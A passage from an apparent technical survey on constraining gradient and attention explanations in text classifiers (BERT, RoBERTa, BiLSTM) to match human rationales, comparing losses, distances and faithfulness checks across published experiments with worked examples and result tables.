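A rationale word whose salience exceeds *m* adds nothing to the loss, so an unmarked word such as "but" can keep a large share of the salience. Comparing each rationale word with the maximum takes *k* comparisons instead of one for every pair of marked and unmarked words. The ratio keeps the loss on a steady scale, since salience can vary by orders of magnitude.

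The *gate loss* is based on the assumption that only some rationale words matter in a given text. It adds up the salience of all the rationale words and applies the constraint with a probability of 1 minus that total. Once one or two of these words have most of the salience, the constraint rarely applies, and the rationale words that don't matter in that text keep a low salience.

Suppose the rationale words "riveting" and "painful" have salience 0.30 and 0.20, and three other words have 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The base loss is (0.30 − 0.5)² + (0.20 − 0.5)² = 0.13. For the order loss, "riveting" adds nothing because its salience exceeds 0.25, the highest among the other words. The salience of "painful" is 0.8 times that value, so it adds 0.2² = 0.04. The rationale words' salience sums to 0.5, so the gate applies the constraint half the time. The second column shows the same text after "riveting"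 has risen to 0.85 and "painful" has fallen to 0.05, with 0.04, 0.03 and 0.03 for the others.

| | "riveting" 0.30, "painful" 0.20 | "riveting" 0.85, "painful" 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Base loss | 0.13 | 0.325 |
| Order loss | 0.04 | 0 |
| Probability that the gate applies the constraint | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The second pattern is better for a favourable review, but its base loss is more than twice as high because "riveting" has more salience than that loss targets and "painful" has less. The order loss is zero only because "painful" still has slightly more salience than the unmarked words. If "but" had the 0.05 and "painful" the 0.04, the order loss would be positive again. The order loss therefore handles useful words missing from the marked set but not useless words in it, which is why Huang and colleagues also combine it with the gate.

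Huang and colleagues describe the gate loss as the base loss with a gate, but its formula sets a target of 1 for every rationale word, not 1/k. For a given rationale total, both targets favour equal shares to the same degree. The higher target only adds pressure to raise the total.

They tested the losses on a convolutional network with two datasets, SST and ACE-2005. The SST rationales came from the sentiment word list. For ACE-2005, the network decided whether each word signalled an event, and a word counted as a rationale if it had signalled one anywhere in the training data. The table gives means over five runs, with standard deviations between 0.002 and 0.008.

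| | SST, accuracy | ACE-2005, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation loss | 0.847 | 0.698 |
| Positive gradients on rationale words | 0.849 | 0.704 |
| Integrated gradients with a target of 1 | 0.848 | 0.703 |
| Base loss | 0.851 | 0.705 |
| Gate loss | 0.852 | 0.714 |
| Order loss | 0.862 | 0.715 |
| Gate and order loss | 0.861 | 0.726 |

On SST, the order loss gained 1.5 percentage points, or about 27 of the 1,821 test sentences. The gate added nothing, probably because about three quarters of the sentences with a match had only one rationale word, so there were no words to choose between. On ACE-2005, which averaged 4.66 rationale words per sentence, both losses helped and combining them gained the most. The two earlier methods, which Huang and colleagues reimplemented, gained at most 0.6 points. These gains are modest, but they suggest that how strictly a loss enforces an imperfect list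 matters more than whether there is a loss.

The salience scores changed during training as the design predicts. Under the base loss, the words that actually signalled events in ACE-2005 gained salience at first, then fell back towards the average of all rationale words after about 1,500 steps. Under the gate loss, their salience stayed high. The order loss also preserved the salience of words for the people and things involved in an event, which were not on the list. These scores come from the same method that the losses guided, so they show that each loss shaped the explanation, but not that the network used different words.

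Huang and colleagues then deliberately damaged the ACE-2005 rationales. When they removed up to 30 per cent of the rationale words at random, F1 fell only slightly with the order loss, but almost to the level of ordinary training with the base loss. When they marked extra words at random, F1 fell by at most 0.6 points with the gate loss at 15 per cent false words. With the base loss, it fell below ordinary training before the share of false words reached 10 per cent, so a strict loss on poor rationales can be worse than none. They tested the order loss only on missing words and the gate loss only on false words, the defects each was designed for. They did not test how the order loss copes with false words, which it must also rank above every unmarked word.

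The random gate also worked better than switching the constraint off once the rationale total passed a fixed threshold. The fixed threshold gave an F1 between 0.698 and 0.711, depending on its value, and a developer would have to tune it as an extra parameter.

### Constraining BERT and RoBERTa

In pretrained transformers, researchers have mostly constrained gradient×input. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Model Where to Attend*, trained BERT to judge the sentiment towards one aspect of a product, such as a laptop's performance, in reviews that may praise one aspect and criticise another. Annotators had marked the opinion words for each aspect. The salience sᵢ is a word's share of the absolute gradient×input, and the loss is

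L_expl = −Σᵢ zᵢsᵢ.

This loss is the negative of the rationale total. The two patterns in the example above would score −0.5 and −0.9, so the better one gets the lower loss, and equal shares are not required. The loss still rewards reducing the salience of every unmarked word, which makes more sense with careful annotation than with a word list.

Training with the constraint raised accuracy on laptop reviews from 81.1 to 82.3 per cent. When Cheng and colleagues kept only the five words with the highest salience in the model, accuracy rose much more, from 33.7 to 59.7 per cent. Marking opinion words in a tenth of the training examples, about 150, was enough to raise accuracy on these five words to 42.2 per cent. The researchers also added to each test sentence a new aspect with the opposite sentiment. Accuracy on these sentences improved by 2.3 to 9.2 points on all four datasets, so the model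 had become somewhat better at ignoring opinions about other aspects. These opinions still misled it easily, and its accuracy on the laptop reviews reached only 48.7 per cent.

Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, use no rationales. In each training text, they flag the quarter of tokens with the largest absolute gradient×input and penalise the mean of their squared scores. They trained RoBERTa on three kinds of text, such as film and hotel reviews, and tested it on a fourth. The hardest case was Twitter posts, where F1 was 0.244 lower than on the training domains. The gap was 0.261 when they flagged tokens at random. The standard deviations were about 0.02 over eight runs, so this difference is weak evidence that choosing tokens by gradient×input helps. Among established methods for handling new domains,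 the best had a gap of 0.238, which is indistinguishable from 0.244.

The method cannot distinguish a shortcut from a good reason, so it penalises "riveting" and an actor's name alike if both rank near the top in salience. Harkare and colleagues also compute the scores at RoBERTa's last layer, where each position holds information from many words, so the objection to reading attention weights as word scores applies to these gradients too.

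### Differentiating twice

Training adjusts the parameters by differentiating the loss with respect to them. A loss on gradient salience already contains a derivative with respect to the embeddings, so training has to differentiate a derivative. One training step goes as follows:

1. The program runs the model forward to get the prediction.
2. It runs backwards to the embeddings to get the gradients, and keeps a record of this calculation.
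3. It computes the salience, the explanation loss and the total loss.
4. It runs backwards again to the parameters, this time also through the recorded calculation from step 2.

For the one-parameter model f = tanh(θx), where tanh flattens out as its value nears −1 or 1, step 2 gives the gradient with respect to x, θ(1 − tanh²(θx)). Step 4 differentiates this with respect to θ. Doing so doesn't require the full table of second derivatives, but it does require the extra pass and the memory for the record, neither of which is needed for a loss on attention weights.

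Computing integrated gradients takes time proportional to the number of points on the path. Liu and Avci's ordinary training took 1 minute, compared with 6 minutes using 10 points and 30 minutes using 50. At that rate, training with a plain gradient, which needs one point, would have taken under 2 minutes. They saved some time by treating the embeddings along the path as constants, so the explanation loss did not adjust them directly. The embeddings still changed because the classification loss adapted them to the rest of the network. The nearest neighbours of "gay" had been mostly swear words, but the closest was now the padding token, which fills up short texts.

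The activation function can also matter. A ReLU unit has a constant slope on each side of zero, so its second derivative is zero on both sides. Srinivas and Fleuret's loss penalised second derivatives with respect to the input, so they replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth version. A loss on first derivatives still works with ReLU because the slopes depend on the weights, and Ross and colleagues used this combination successfully.

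### Which output to differentiate

Training can lower an explanation loss on a single logit by adding the same function to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Let *a* measure how strongly an actor's name features in a review, and let the logits for "positive" and "negative" be 3a and −3a. Subtracting 3a from both gives 0 and −6a. The difference is still 6a, so every prediction is the same, but the gradient of the positive logit with respect to *a* drops from 3 to 0, and so does any penalty on that gradient. In the altered image classifier from *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, heatmaps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the picture showed, while the alteration did not affect heatmaps based on probabilities.

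In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) therefore generally favour probabilities, but point out that the gradient of a probability vanishes when the model is nearly certain. With two labels, the gradient of each candidate output equals the gradient of the logit difference times a multiplier that depends on *p*, the probability of the correct label. The table gives the size of this multiplier for each output.

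| Output | Multiplier | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p(1 − p) | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Classification loss | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Sum of both log-probabilities | 2p − 1 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A squared penalty on the gradient of the classification loss is 2,500 times weaker at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5, so it has little effect on the parameters of a model that has become confident through a shortcut. Ross and colleagues instead penalise the gradient of the sum of log-probabilities, which vanishes where the model is undecided. This matters less for suppressing a shortcut, and they report that penalising log-probabilities worked best in practice.

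Normalising salience removes the multiplier but can't restore precision. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that loss gradients for confident predictions are so close to zero that noise from training can easily dominate them. Dividing by their sum would enlarge the noise along with the signal.

The log-odds avoid both problems, because they depend only on probabilities and their gradient does not shrink as the model becomes more confident. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses them for a related task, finding the training documents that influenced a language model's output. In that task, the usual loss suppressed the gradients of useful tokens that the model predicted with high probability, and negative log-odds restored them. None of the explanation losses above uses log-odds, but switching to them would take one line of code.

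### Small gradients without less reliance

A penalty on raw gradients can fall without changing the ranking of the words. If the gradient is 0.6 for an actor's name and 0.3 for "riveting", dividing both by ten cuts a squared penalty on the name from 0.36 to 0.0036, but the name still has twice the gradient of "riveting". With normalised salience, the name's share stays at two thirds, so the penalty does not change.

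Normalising does not help when only the penalised word saturates. In the model f = tanh(θx) with x = 1, raising θ from 1 to 3 increases the output from 0.76 to 0.995, so the input contributes more, but the gradient falls from 0.42 to 0.03. Training could therefore reduce the penalty on an actor's name by strengthening the model's response to it until the curve is flat, though integrated gradients would reveal this.

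Gradients can also change sharply with almost no change in the output. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, high-frequency wave, ε sin(mx), to the classification loss. With ε = 0.01 and m = 100, the loss changes by at most 0.01, but its derivative can change by 1. A network flexible enough to produce such waves could have small gradients at the training texts and large ones very close to them.

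Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, respond by penalising the largest gradient in a region around each training example:

L_expl = max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖, over all shifts ξ no longer than ε

Entry-by-entry multiplication (⊙) by the mask m confines both the shift and the penalty to irrelevant inputs. If their gradient stays below δ throughout the region, moving them a distance r within it changes the output by at most δr. Finding the exact maximum is infeasible for a large network, so the researchers sample random shifts, search step by step for a bad one, or calculate an upper limit. All three take more computation than a single gradient. The researchers report about 20 per cent fewer test errors than the best earlier methods, with as few as a fifth of the training examples marked. Most of their datasets contain images, though they extended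 the method to text and BERT. The size of the region is critical in text, because a small region around the embedding of one actor's name may not reach the embedding of any other actor's name.

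## Training with a constraint on attention weights

An explanation loss on attention weights takes less computation than one on gradients, because the forward pass already produces the weights and training has to differentiate only once. Kamp and colleagues note that recent research on learning from rationales with BERT-like models has taken this approach. However, fast implementations of attention, such as FlashAttention, never store the full table of weights, so a developer who uses one has to compute the constrained weights separately.

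The developer also has to choose which of the model's many attention weights to constrain, what values they should take, and how to measure their distance from those values.

### Choosing a layer and heads

Researchers usually constrain the attention weights from the classification token to the words, because the classifier takes the vector at that token's position as input. In the last layer, no other position's weights can affect the prediction.

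Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, constrained these weights in BERT's last layer, which worked better than constraining earlier layers. Their model classified sentence pairs like those in MNLI by whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They constrained each of the layer's 12 heads alone to see which benefited most, then constrained the best 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together, and found that three worked best. Stacey et al. suggest that heads have different functions, so pushing all of them towards the same words can hurt performance.

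For hate speech, *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* reports that the choice of which attention weights to constrain made little difference. Its method, supervised rational attention (SRA), constrains head 7 in layer 8 of BERT, counting from 0. The researchers also tried every other head in that layer, and the average over heads in each layer from 6 to 11. Agreement with the rationales, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.52 and 0.55 in all these settings. The paper presents this as robustness, but it also suggests that the loss can train almost any head to pick out the words people mark, regardless of what that head contributes to the prediction.

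Constraining one head still lets the other 143 pass information about unmarked words to the classifier. A developer can instead add a final attention layer, constrain its weights, and predict only from its weighted average. Stacey and colleagues tried this, and it improved accuracy slightly less than constraining three existing heads. But the averaged vectors still mix information from many words, so unmarked words can still affect the prediction.

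*Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral values in texts, builds the rationale into the attention instead. A separate component learns from human rationales to predict which tokens people would mark. The classifier then averages its token vectors with the weights

a = (1 − α) · a_base + α · a_rat,

where a_base is the model's own attention and a_rat is the predicted rationale. The predicted rationale therefore sets part of the weights directly, even for new texts. Training also determines α, however, so the model can learn to give the rationale only a small share.

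### Turning a rationale into a target

Attention weights add up to 1, whereas a binary rationale with *k* marked words adds up to *k*. Stacey and colleagues therefore divide it by *k* to get the target:

tᵢ = zᵢ / k

This is the target of the base loss in the previous section. SRA doesn't divide by the number of marked words, and instead compares each marked word's weight with 1. If a text has five marked words, the best possible weights are still 0.2 each, but the squared errors add up to 5 × 0.8² = 3.2 instead of 0. SRA also divides this sum by the number of tokens, so its loss weight of 10 isn't comparable with the 1.0 that Stacey and colleagues used for BERT.

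Texts without a rationale also need target attention weights. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained a network to identify how one person or thing in a sentence feels about, or affects, another. When the sentence states no such relation, their target gives every word the same weight, which trains the model to spread its attention evenly.

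SRA omits the attention loss for inoffensive posts, so it does not constrain where the head attends in them. In one inoffensive post containing a reclaimed slur, the head put 99 per cent of its attention on the slur, although the model correctly labelled the post as acceptable. A moderator would learn little from a heatmap of those weights about why the model accepted the post.

Annotators can also write a sentence explaining a label. For a premise about a dog swimming and a hypothesis about a dog sleeping, one annotator wrote that a dog cannot sleep while it swims. Stacey and colleagues marked every word in the premise and hypothesis, except stop words, that also appeared in the explanation. Using the marked words as the target for attention raised validation accuracy from 89.89 to 90.35 per cent, almost as much as using words that annotators had highlighted (90.41). Averaging the two targets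 gave 90.46.

### Choosing a distance

The usual distances between the attention weights *a* and the target *t* are

squared error = Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)²

KL(t ‖ a) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / aᵢ)

KL(a ‖ t) = Σᵢ aᵢ log(aᵢ / tᵢ)

Cross-entropy, −Σᵢ tᵢ log aᵢ, differs from KL(t ‖ a) by a term that depends only on the target t, so the two losses have the same derivatives and train the model in the same way.

Suppose a text consists of "riveting", "accomplished" and "film", and annotators marked the first two. The exact target is (0.5, 0.5, 0), but softmax gives every word some attention, and KL(a ‖ t) is infinite if a word with a target of 0 receives any. The example therefore uses a smoothed target of (0.49, 0.49, 0.02).

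| | Attention weights | Squared error | KL(t ‖ a) | KL(a ‖ t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores "accomplished" | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.46 | 1.57 | 0.62 |
| Attends to "film" | 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.90 |

KL(t ‖ a) weights each word by its target, so it mainly penalizes giving almost no attention to a marked word. KL(a ‖ t) weights each word by the attention it receives, so it mainly penalizes attention to unmarked words. If the rationales include redundant words, KL(t ‖ a) still forces the model to attend to them. If the rationales omit important words, KL(a ‖ t) strongly discourages the model from attending to them.

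Squared error ranks the two patterns in the same order as KL(t ‖ a) but gives a much weaker gradient for ignored words. For a softmax head, the derivative of KL(t ‖ a) with respect to a word's score before softmax is aᵢ − tᵢ, or −0.48 for "accomplished" in the first pattern. The derivative of the squared error is only −0.02, because softmax multiplies it by the word's own tiny weight. A head that attends mostly to one marked word can therefore stay that way. Stacey and colleagues found that squared error worked better than KL for their task. The weaker gradient for ignored words may be the reason, though they don't test this.

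### More plausible, and sometimes more faithful

Zhong and colleagues applied KL(t ‖ a), with a loss weight of 0.3, to a BiLSTM with one attention layer. They used MPQA, which contains opinions between people or things, and GFBF, which records whether one thing helps or harms another. In "I respect my collaborator", the rationale is "respect". For comparison, they trained a version with no constraint on attention that predicted the marked words as an extra task. In the table, the F-scores are for models that also have to detect whether a relation exists, and the accuracies are for models that are told one exists.

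| | MPQA, F-score | MPQA, accuracy | GFBF, F-score | GFBF, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 32.7 | 62.4 | 60.4 | 80.4 |
| Predicting the marked words | 34.9 | 63.0 | 61.4 | 85.1 |
| Constrained attention | 37.6 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 88.7 |

The constraint improved every score by 5 to 8 points, more than the extra task did with the same annotations. With rationales for only 4 per cent of the MPQA examples or 7 per cent of the GFBF examples, the gain was still about 2.5 points.

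The faithfulness test replaced each word with an unknown-word token to find the one whose replacement lowered the model's confidence most. It then counted how many words must be checked, from highest attention to lowest, to reach that word. For correct predictions on GFBF, ordinary attention required checking 8.5 words on average, and 78 per cent of the attention lay on words ranked above the most influential one. A random ranking would put about half of it there, so ordinary attention was systematically misleading. With constrained attention, the average fell to 2.0 words, and the share of attention on higher-ranked words fell to 10 per cent.

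On MPQA, the constraint made attention more plausible, but still not faithful. Crowd workers compared heatmaps from the two models in about 700 judgements, preferring the constrained model's attention in 34.7 per cent and the ordinary model's in 18.0 per cent, with the rest tied. When words were ranked by the constrained model's attention, it took 17 words to reach the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69 per cent of the attention, which is worse than a random ranking.

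Zhong and colleagues suspect that the length of the rationales explains the difference. MPQA rationales average more than four words and GFBF rationales fewer than two. In the MPQA rationale "dissatisfaction over", for example, "over" may be unnecessary for the prediction, but the target gives it half of the attention, and KL(t ‖ a) is high when the model gives it little. The test also checks for a single influential word, so it may underrate attention when several words share the influence. Another possible cause is the BiLSTM, whose hidden states at marked words can contain evidence from elsewhere in the sentence.

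### Gains on unfamiliar sentence pairs

Stacey and colleagues tested whether an attention loss improves predictions on data unlike the training data. They trained BERT on about 550,000 sentence pairs from SNLI and averaged the results over 25 random starts. As a control, they shuffled each target within the premise and within the hypothesis, so that the loss still constrained attention but the targets no longer marked the right words. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

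| Test data | Ordinary BERT | Three constrained heads | Constrained extra layer | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 90.09 | 89.50 |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 79.96 | 78.84 |
| MNLI | 72.40 | 73.28 | 73.06 | 71.4 |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | 57.85 | – |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | 31.47 | – |

SNLI-hard contains pairs that a model fails to classify from the hypothesis alone, and HANS contains pairs on which common grammatical shortcuts fail. Constraining three heads produces small gains on SNLI, SNLI-hard and MNLI that remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The gain on HANS is not significant after this correction. The constraint does not help on ANLI, whose pairs people designed to be difficult for models.

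Training with shuffled targets lowered accuracy below that of ordinary BERT, so the gains came from the words that people chose and not merely from regularising attention. The constraint also changed attention weights that the loss did not cover. When the loss constrained three heads in the last layer, the second-to-last layer gave 55 per cent of its attention to the premise (with the separator after it), compared with 31 per cent in ordinary BERT. This shift fits the larger gain on SNLI-hard than on SNLI, because SNLI-hard pairs require the model to read the premise.

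Stacey and colleagues also adapted an earlier method by Pruthi and colleagues that averages the attention of all heads and applies a KL loss. It matched their own method on MNLI, at 73.27 per cent, but gained only about half as much on SNLI. Selecting heads and using squared error therefore seem to matter less on unfamiliar data. The benefit was also smaller for DeBERTa, a stronger model, whose accuracy on SNLI rose only from 92.59 to 92.69 per cent.

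### High overlap without more faithful attention

SRA produced the largest increases in agreement with rationales, but other measurements changed much less. The researchers trained BERT on HateXplain and varied the weight of the explanation loss. IoU F1 counts a post as a match if the intersection of the highlighted and marked words is more than half the size of their union. Token F1 scores individual words.

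| Loss weight | IoU F1 | Token F1 | Classification F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.019 | 0.122 | 0.671 |
| 0.05 | 0.397 | 0.540 | 0.670 |
| 1 | 0.503 | 0.619 | 0.685 |
| 10 | 0.537 | 0.648 | 0.683 |
| 100 | 0.572 | 0.678 | 0.694 |

Most of the increase in overlap occurs at a loss weight of only 0.05, where classification F1 is unchanged. Overlap before the constraint was unusually low, at 0.019, because the chosen head barely attended to marked words. An earlier evaluation of BERT's attention on the same dataset gave an IoU F1 of 0.130.

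High overlap on test posts shows that the head has learned to find the words people would mark in new posts. This could help a moderator who wants the offensive words highlighted. But high overlap doesn't show that the classifier uses those words, because a head can learn to mark them as a side task while the label depends on information from other heads. The predictions give little sign that reliance changed much. As the loss weight rose from 0 to 100, three AUC scores for posts that mention social groups each changed by less than 0.004.

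The comprehensiveness scores (higher is better) don't suggest that the attention became more faithful either. At a loss weight of 10, SRA scored 0.417, below both ordinary BERT's attention (0.447) and LIME on ordinary BERT (0.436). The highest score was 0.500, for LIME on a version of BERT trained with an earlier attention loss. That model's own attention scored 0.424, so its constrained weights identified the influential words less well than LIME did. SRA did better on sufficiency (lower is better), scoring −0.013 against 0.057 for ordinary BERT's attention.

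The gap in comprehensiveness is wider on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments. SRA's attention reached an IoU F1 of 0.716 but a comprehensiveness of 0.454. For the same type of model without the constraint, comprehensiveness was 0.909 with LIME and 0.846 with SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution from the outputs for many combinations of words. SHAP's IoU F1 was 0.660, so the ordinary model probably already relied largely on words that people mark, and the constraint had little to correct. These figures compare different trained models, so part of the gap may reflect how much each model's output changes when words are removed. Running LIME or SHAP on the SRA model would separate the effect of the model from that of the explanation method.

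Researchers can also use other attribution methods to check whether the constraint changes more than the attention weights. When Ferreira and colleagues constrained attention on film-review sentences, the attention weights' agreement with the rationales rose from 35.6 to 78.6 out of 100, but gradient×input's agreement stayed at about 51.

### When annotators disagree

The studies above mostly reduce several annotators' marks to one rationale. In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried other targets with SRA on the same two hate speech datasets. A union target includes every word that any annotator marked, while a soft target gives each word a value based on how many annotators marked it. The soft versions also replaced the single label with the distribution of annotators' labels. AUPRC measures how well attention ranks marked words above unmarked ones without a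 fixed cut-off.

| Target | English, IoU F1 | English, AUPRC | Portuguese, IoU F1 | Portuguese, AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.763 |
| Soft, with KL(t ‖ a) | 0.530 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.814 |
| Soft, with cross-entropy | 0.372 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.663 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better, but the evidence is mixed for SRA. The soft target with KL has the best AUPRC in English, while the majority target is best on both measures in Portuguese. The majority target also has the highest comprehensiveness in Portuguese, at 0.454 compared with 0.388 for the soft target with KL.

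One soft version scores 0.530 and the other 0.372. The choice between cross-entropy and KL(t ‖ a) can't explain this gap, because the two have the same derivatives up to a constant factor. Chance or a difference in normalisation is a more likely cause, since each new result comes from a single random start. This is a reason to be cautious about the other differences in score too. Muscato and colleagues also found no significant differences between hard and soft measures on the English data.

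They acknowledge that attention may not reflect the model's reasoning. They asked five people to rate the faithfulness of 40 explanations, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such ratings can only measure plausibility.

### The same loss on attention and on gradients

Qureshi and colleagues applied the same loss, KL(t ‖ s), to four kinds of word salience, training a separate model for each: attention averaged over the heads of the last layer, gradient×input, integrated gradients and LIME. They trained RoBERTa on HateXplain and a multilingual relative of it on BullySent, a set of about 6,400 social media posts that mix Hindi and English. The table gives classification F1, IoU (the overlap between rationales and words above a salience threshold), and the fall in confidence when those words are removed.

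| Signal in the loss | English, F1 | English, IoU | English, fall | Hindi-English, F1 | Hindi-English, IoU | Hindi-English, fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | – | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Gradient×input | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| LIME | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

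On the English posts, attention agreed best with the rationales, but removing the words chosen by integrated gradients lowered confidence more. On the Hindi-English posts, removing the words chosen by attention lowered confidence the least. Qureshi and colleagues say that their training improves both plausibility and faithfulness, but the table doesn't give these scores for models trained without the loss. The rankings also depend on how they select the words. When they took a fixed number of top words from the English posts instead of using a threshold, the fall in confidence for gradient×input rose from 0.35 to 0.63, almost the same as attention's 0.64.

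## Checking whether the constraint changed which words the model uses

An explanation loss trains the guided signal to agree with the rationale, so that agreement cannot show whether the model now relies on different words. Someone can also deliberately train a model to make either signal misleading. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) showed this for attention, and *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) showed it for gradients. A developer therefore needs attribution methods that the loss did not guide to check whether the constraint worked.

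### Six ways of scoring the same model

Ferreira and colleagues compared attention and gradients as guides and then examined the trained models with unguided methods. They used BigBird-RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer transformer built for long texts, and trained it to label SST sentences as positive or negative. For each setup they trained 15 models with different random starts. The explanation loss was the mean absolute difference between the word scores and the target, and it guided one of three signals:

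- *Top-layer attention* is the attention from the classification token in the last layer, averaged over heads.
- *Attention rollout* combines the attention weights of all layers.
- *Gradient×input* is computed from the output back to the embeddings, here without its sign.

Top-layer attention is a local signal because it comes from one layer, while the other two signals are global because they reflect the computation across all layers.

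The unguided methods were ALTI and two versions of DecompX, which need too much time or memory to use during training. ALTI splits the output of each attention block into contributions from each position, using the vectors as well as the weights, and then combines the layers much as rollout does. *DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) keeps a separate vector for each input word's contribution and passes these vectors through the network without mixing them. It also covers the feed-forward networks, which ALTI leaves out. One version stops at the last layer, while the other continues through the classification head, which turns a vector into a prediction, and so gives each word a signed contribution to the label. When Ferreira and colleagues tested ordinarily trained models by removing or keeping the top-ranked words, ALTI and both versions of DecompX gave the most faithful rankings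 of the six methods.

They measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, expressed here as the percentage chance that a marked word scores higher than an unmarked one. Random scores give an AUC of about 50.

### Joint training moved little except the attention weights

The table shows the AUC on SST validation sentences after training with the usual sum of classification loss and weighted explanation loss. Each row is a set of models trained in a different way, and each column is a method of scoring words.

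| Guide | Attention | Rollout | Gradient×input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Gradient×input | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention raised the attention weights' agreement with the marked words from 35.6, worse than chance, to 78.6. Agreement barely changed for DecompX with the classification head (58.5 to 58.4) or gradient×input (50.7 to 50.6). ALTI rose by 5.5 points, but it includes the top-layer attention weights, so some of that rise may come directly from the guided weights. A developer who looked only at the attention heatmap would conclude that the model had learned to use the marked words.

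Agreement could stay the same while the model switched from some unmarked words to others. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also used Kendall's τ to compare each method's word rankings in ordinary and guided models. Two ordinary models with different random starts already rank words somewhat differently, so the reference was the correlation between ordinary models. When attention was the guide, the attention rankings changed far more than random starts would explain, while the other methods' rankings mostly did not.

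The global guides hardly changed even their own scores: gradient×input rose from 50.7 to 53.8 and rollout from 27.9 to 28.7. Joint training barely enforced the constraint, so these results don't show that constraining gradients cannot work. The researchers tried values of λ from 0.6 to 1.4 and chose among them by classification loss, which favours settings that leave the explanation unchanged. When they raised λ as far as 100, each explanation loss fell to about its lowest achievable value, but the classification loss rose. It rose less with attention than with rollout, and gradient×input showed a similar trade-off.

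### Forcing the explanation loss down

To see what a fully enforced constraint does, Ferreira and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with constrained optimisation:

minimise L_class subject to L_expl ≤ b

The bound *b* is a ceiling on the explanation loss. To find a strict but reachable value, the researchers first trained models on the explanation loss alone and recorded how low it went. They set the validation bound at that level and the training bound at about 1.5 times the lowest training loss.

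Gradient descent cannot handle such a condition directly, so they used Lagrangian relaxation, which turns the condition into a penalty with an adjustable weight μ:

L_class + μ · (L_expl − b), with μ ≥ 0

While the explanation loss exceeds *b*, the bracket is positive, so training raises μ. Once the loss is below *b*, μ can fall. The formula resembles the joint objective, but training adjusts μ until the model meets the bound, whereas λ stays fixed whether or not the model's explanation improves. The researchers kept only models whose validation explanation loss was less than 1.1 times the bound. No jointly trained model would have met this criterion. With rollout as the guide, for example, the loss was 0.064 after joint training and 0.033 after constrained training; the minimum was 0.032.

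| Guide, constrained | Attention | Rollout | Gradient×input | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| Gradient×input | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

The attention constraint raised attention's score to 87.6 but left the scores for both versions of DecompX slightly below their starting values. The rollout constraint raised agreement on every method, including an 18-point gain on DecompX with the head. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that both global guides made the models rely more on the marked words.

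The evidence is considerably weaker for gradient×input than for rollout. Constraining gradient×input raised the score from DecompX with the head by only 2.8 points. On 50 Yelp reviews with rationales, which the models had not seen in training, rollout guidance raised that score from 59.5 to 65.5, while gradient×input guidance left it almost unchanged at 59.2. The gradient constraint did change the scores from the other methods, so it changed something inside the model, but it barely affected the score from DecompX with the head, the method that comes closest to measuring each word's effect on the label.

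High agreement on an unguided method is not conclusive either. Ferreira and colleagues trained some models on the rollout loss alone, without teaching them to predict a label. DecompX with the head still gave these models 77.1, about the same as the 76.9 for the constrained classifiers. They had learned to pass information from marked words to the output, but not what the words meant for the label. The score therefore shows which words reach the output, and interpreting it also requires the model's accuracy.

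### How lower layers keep the unmarked words in play

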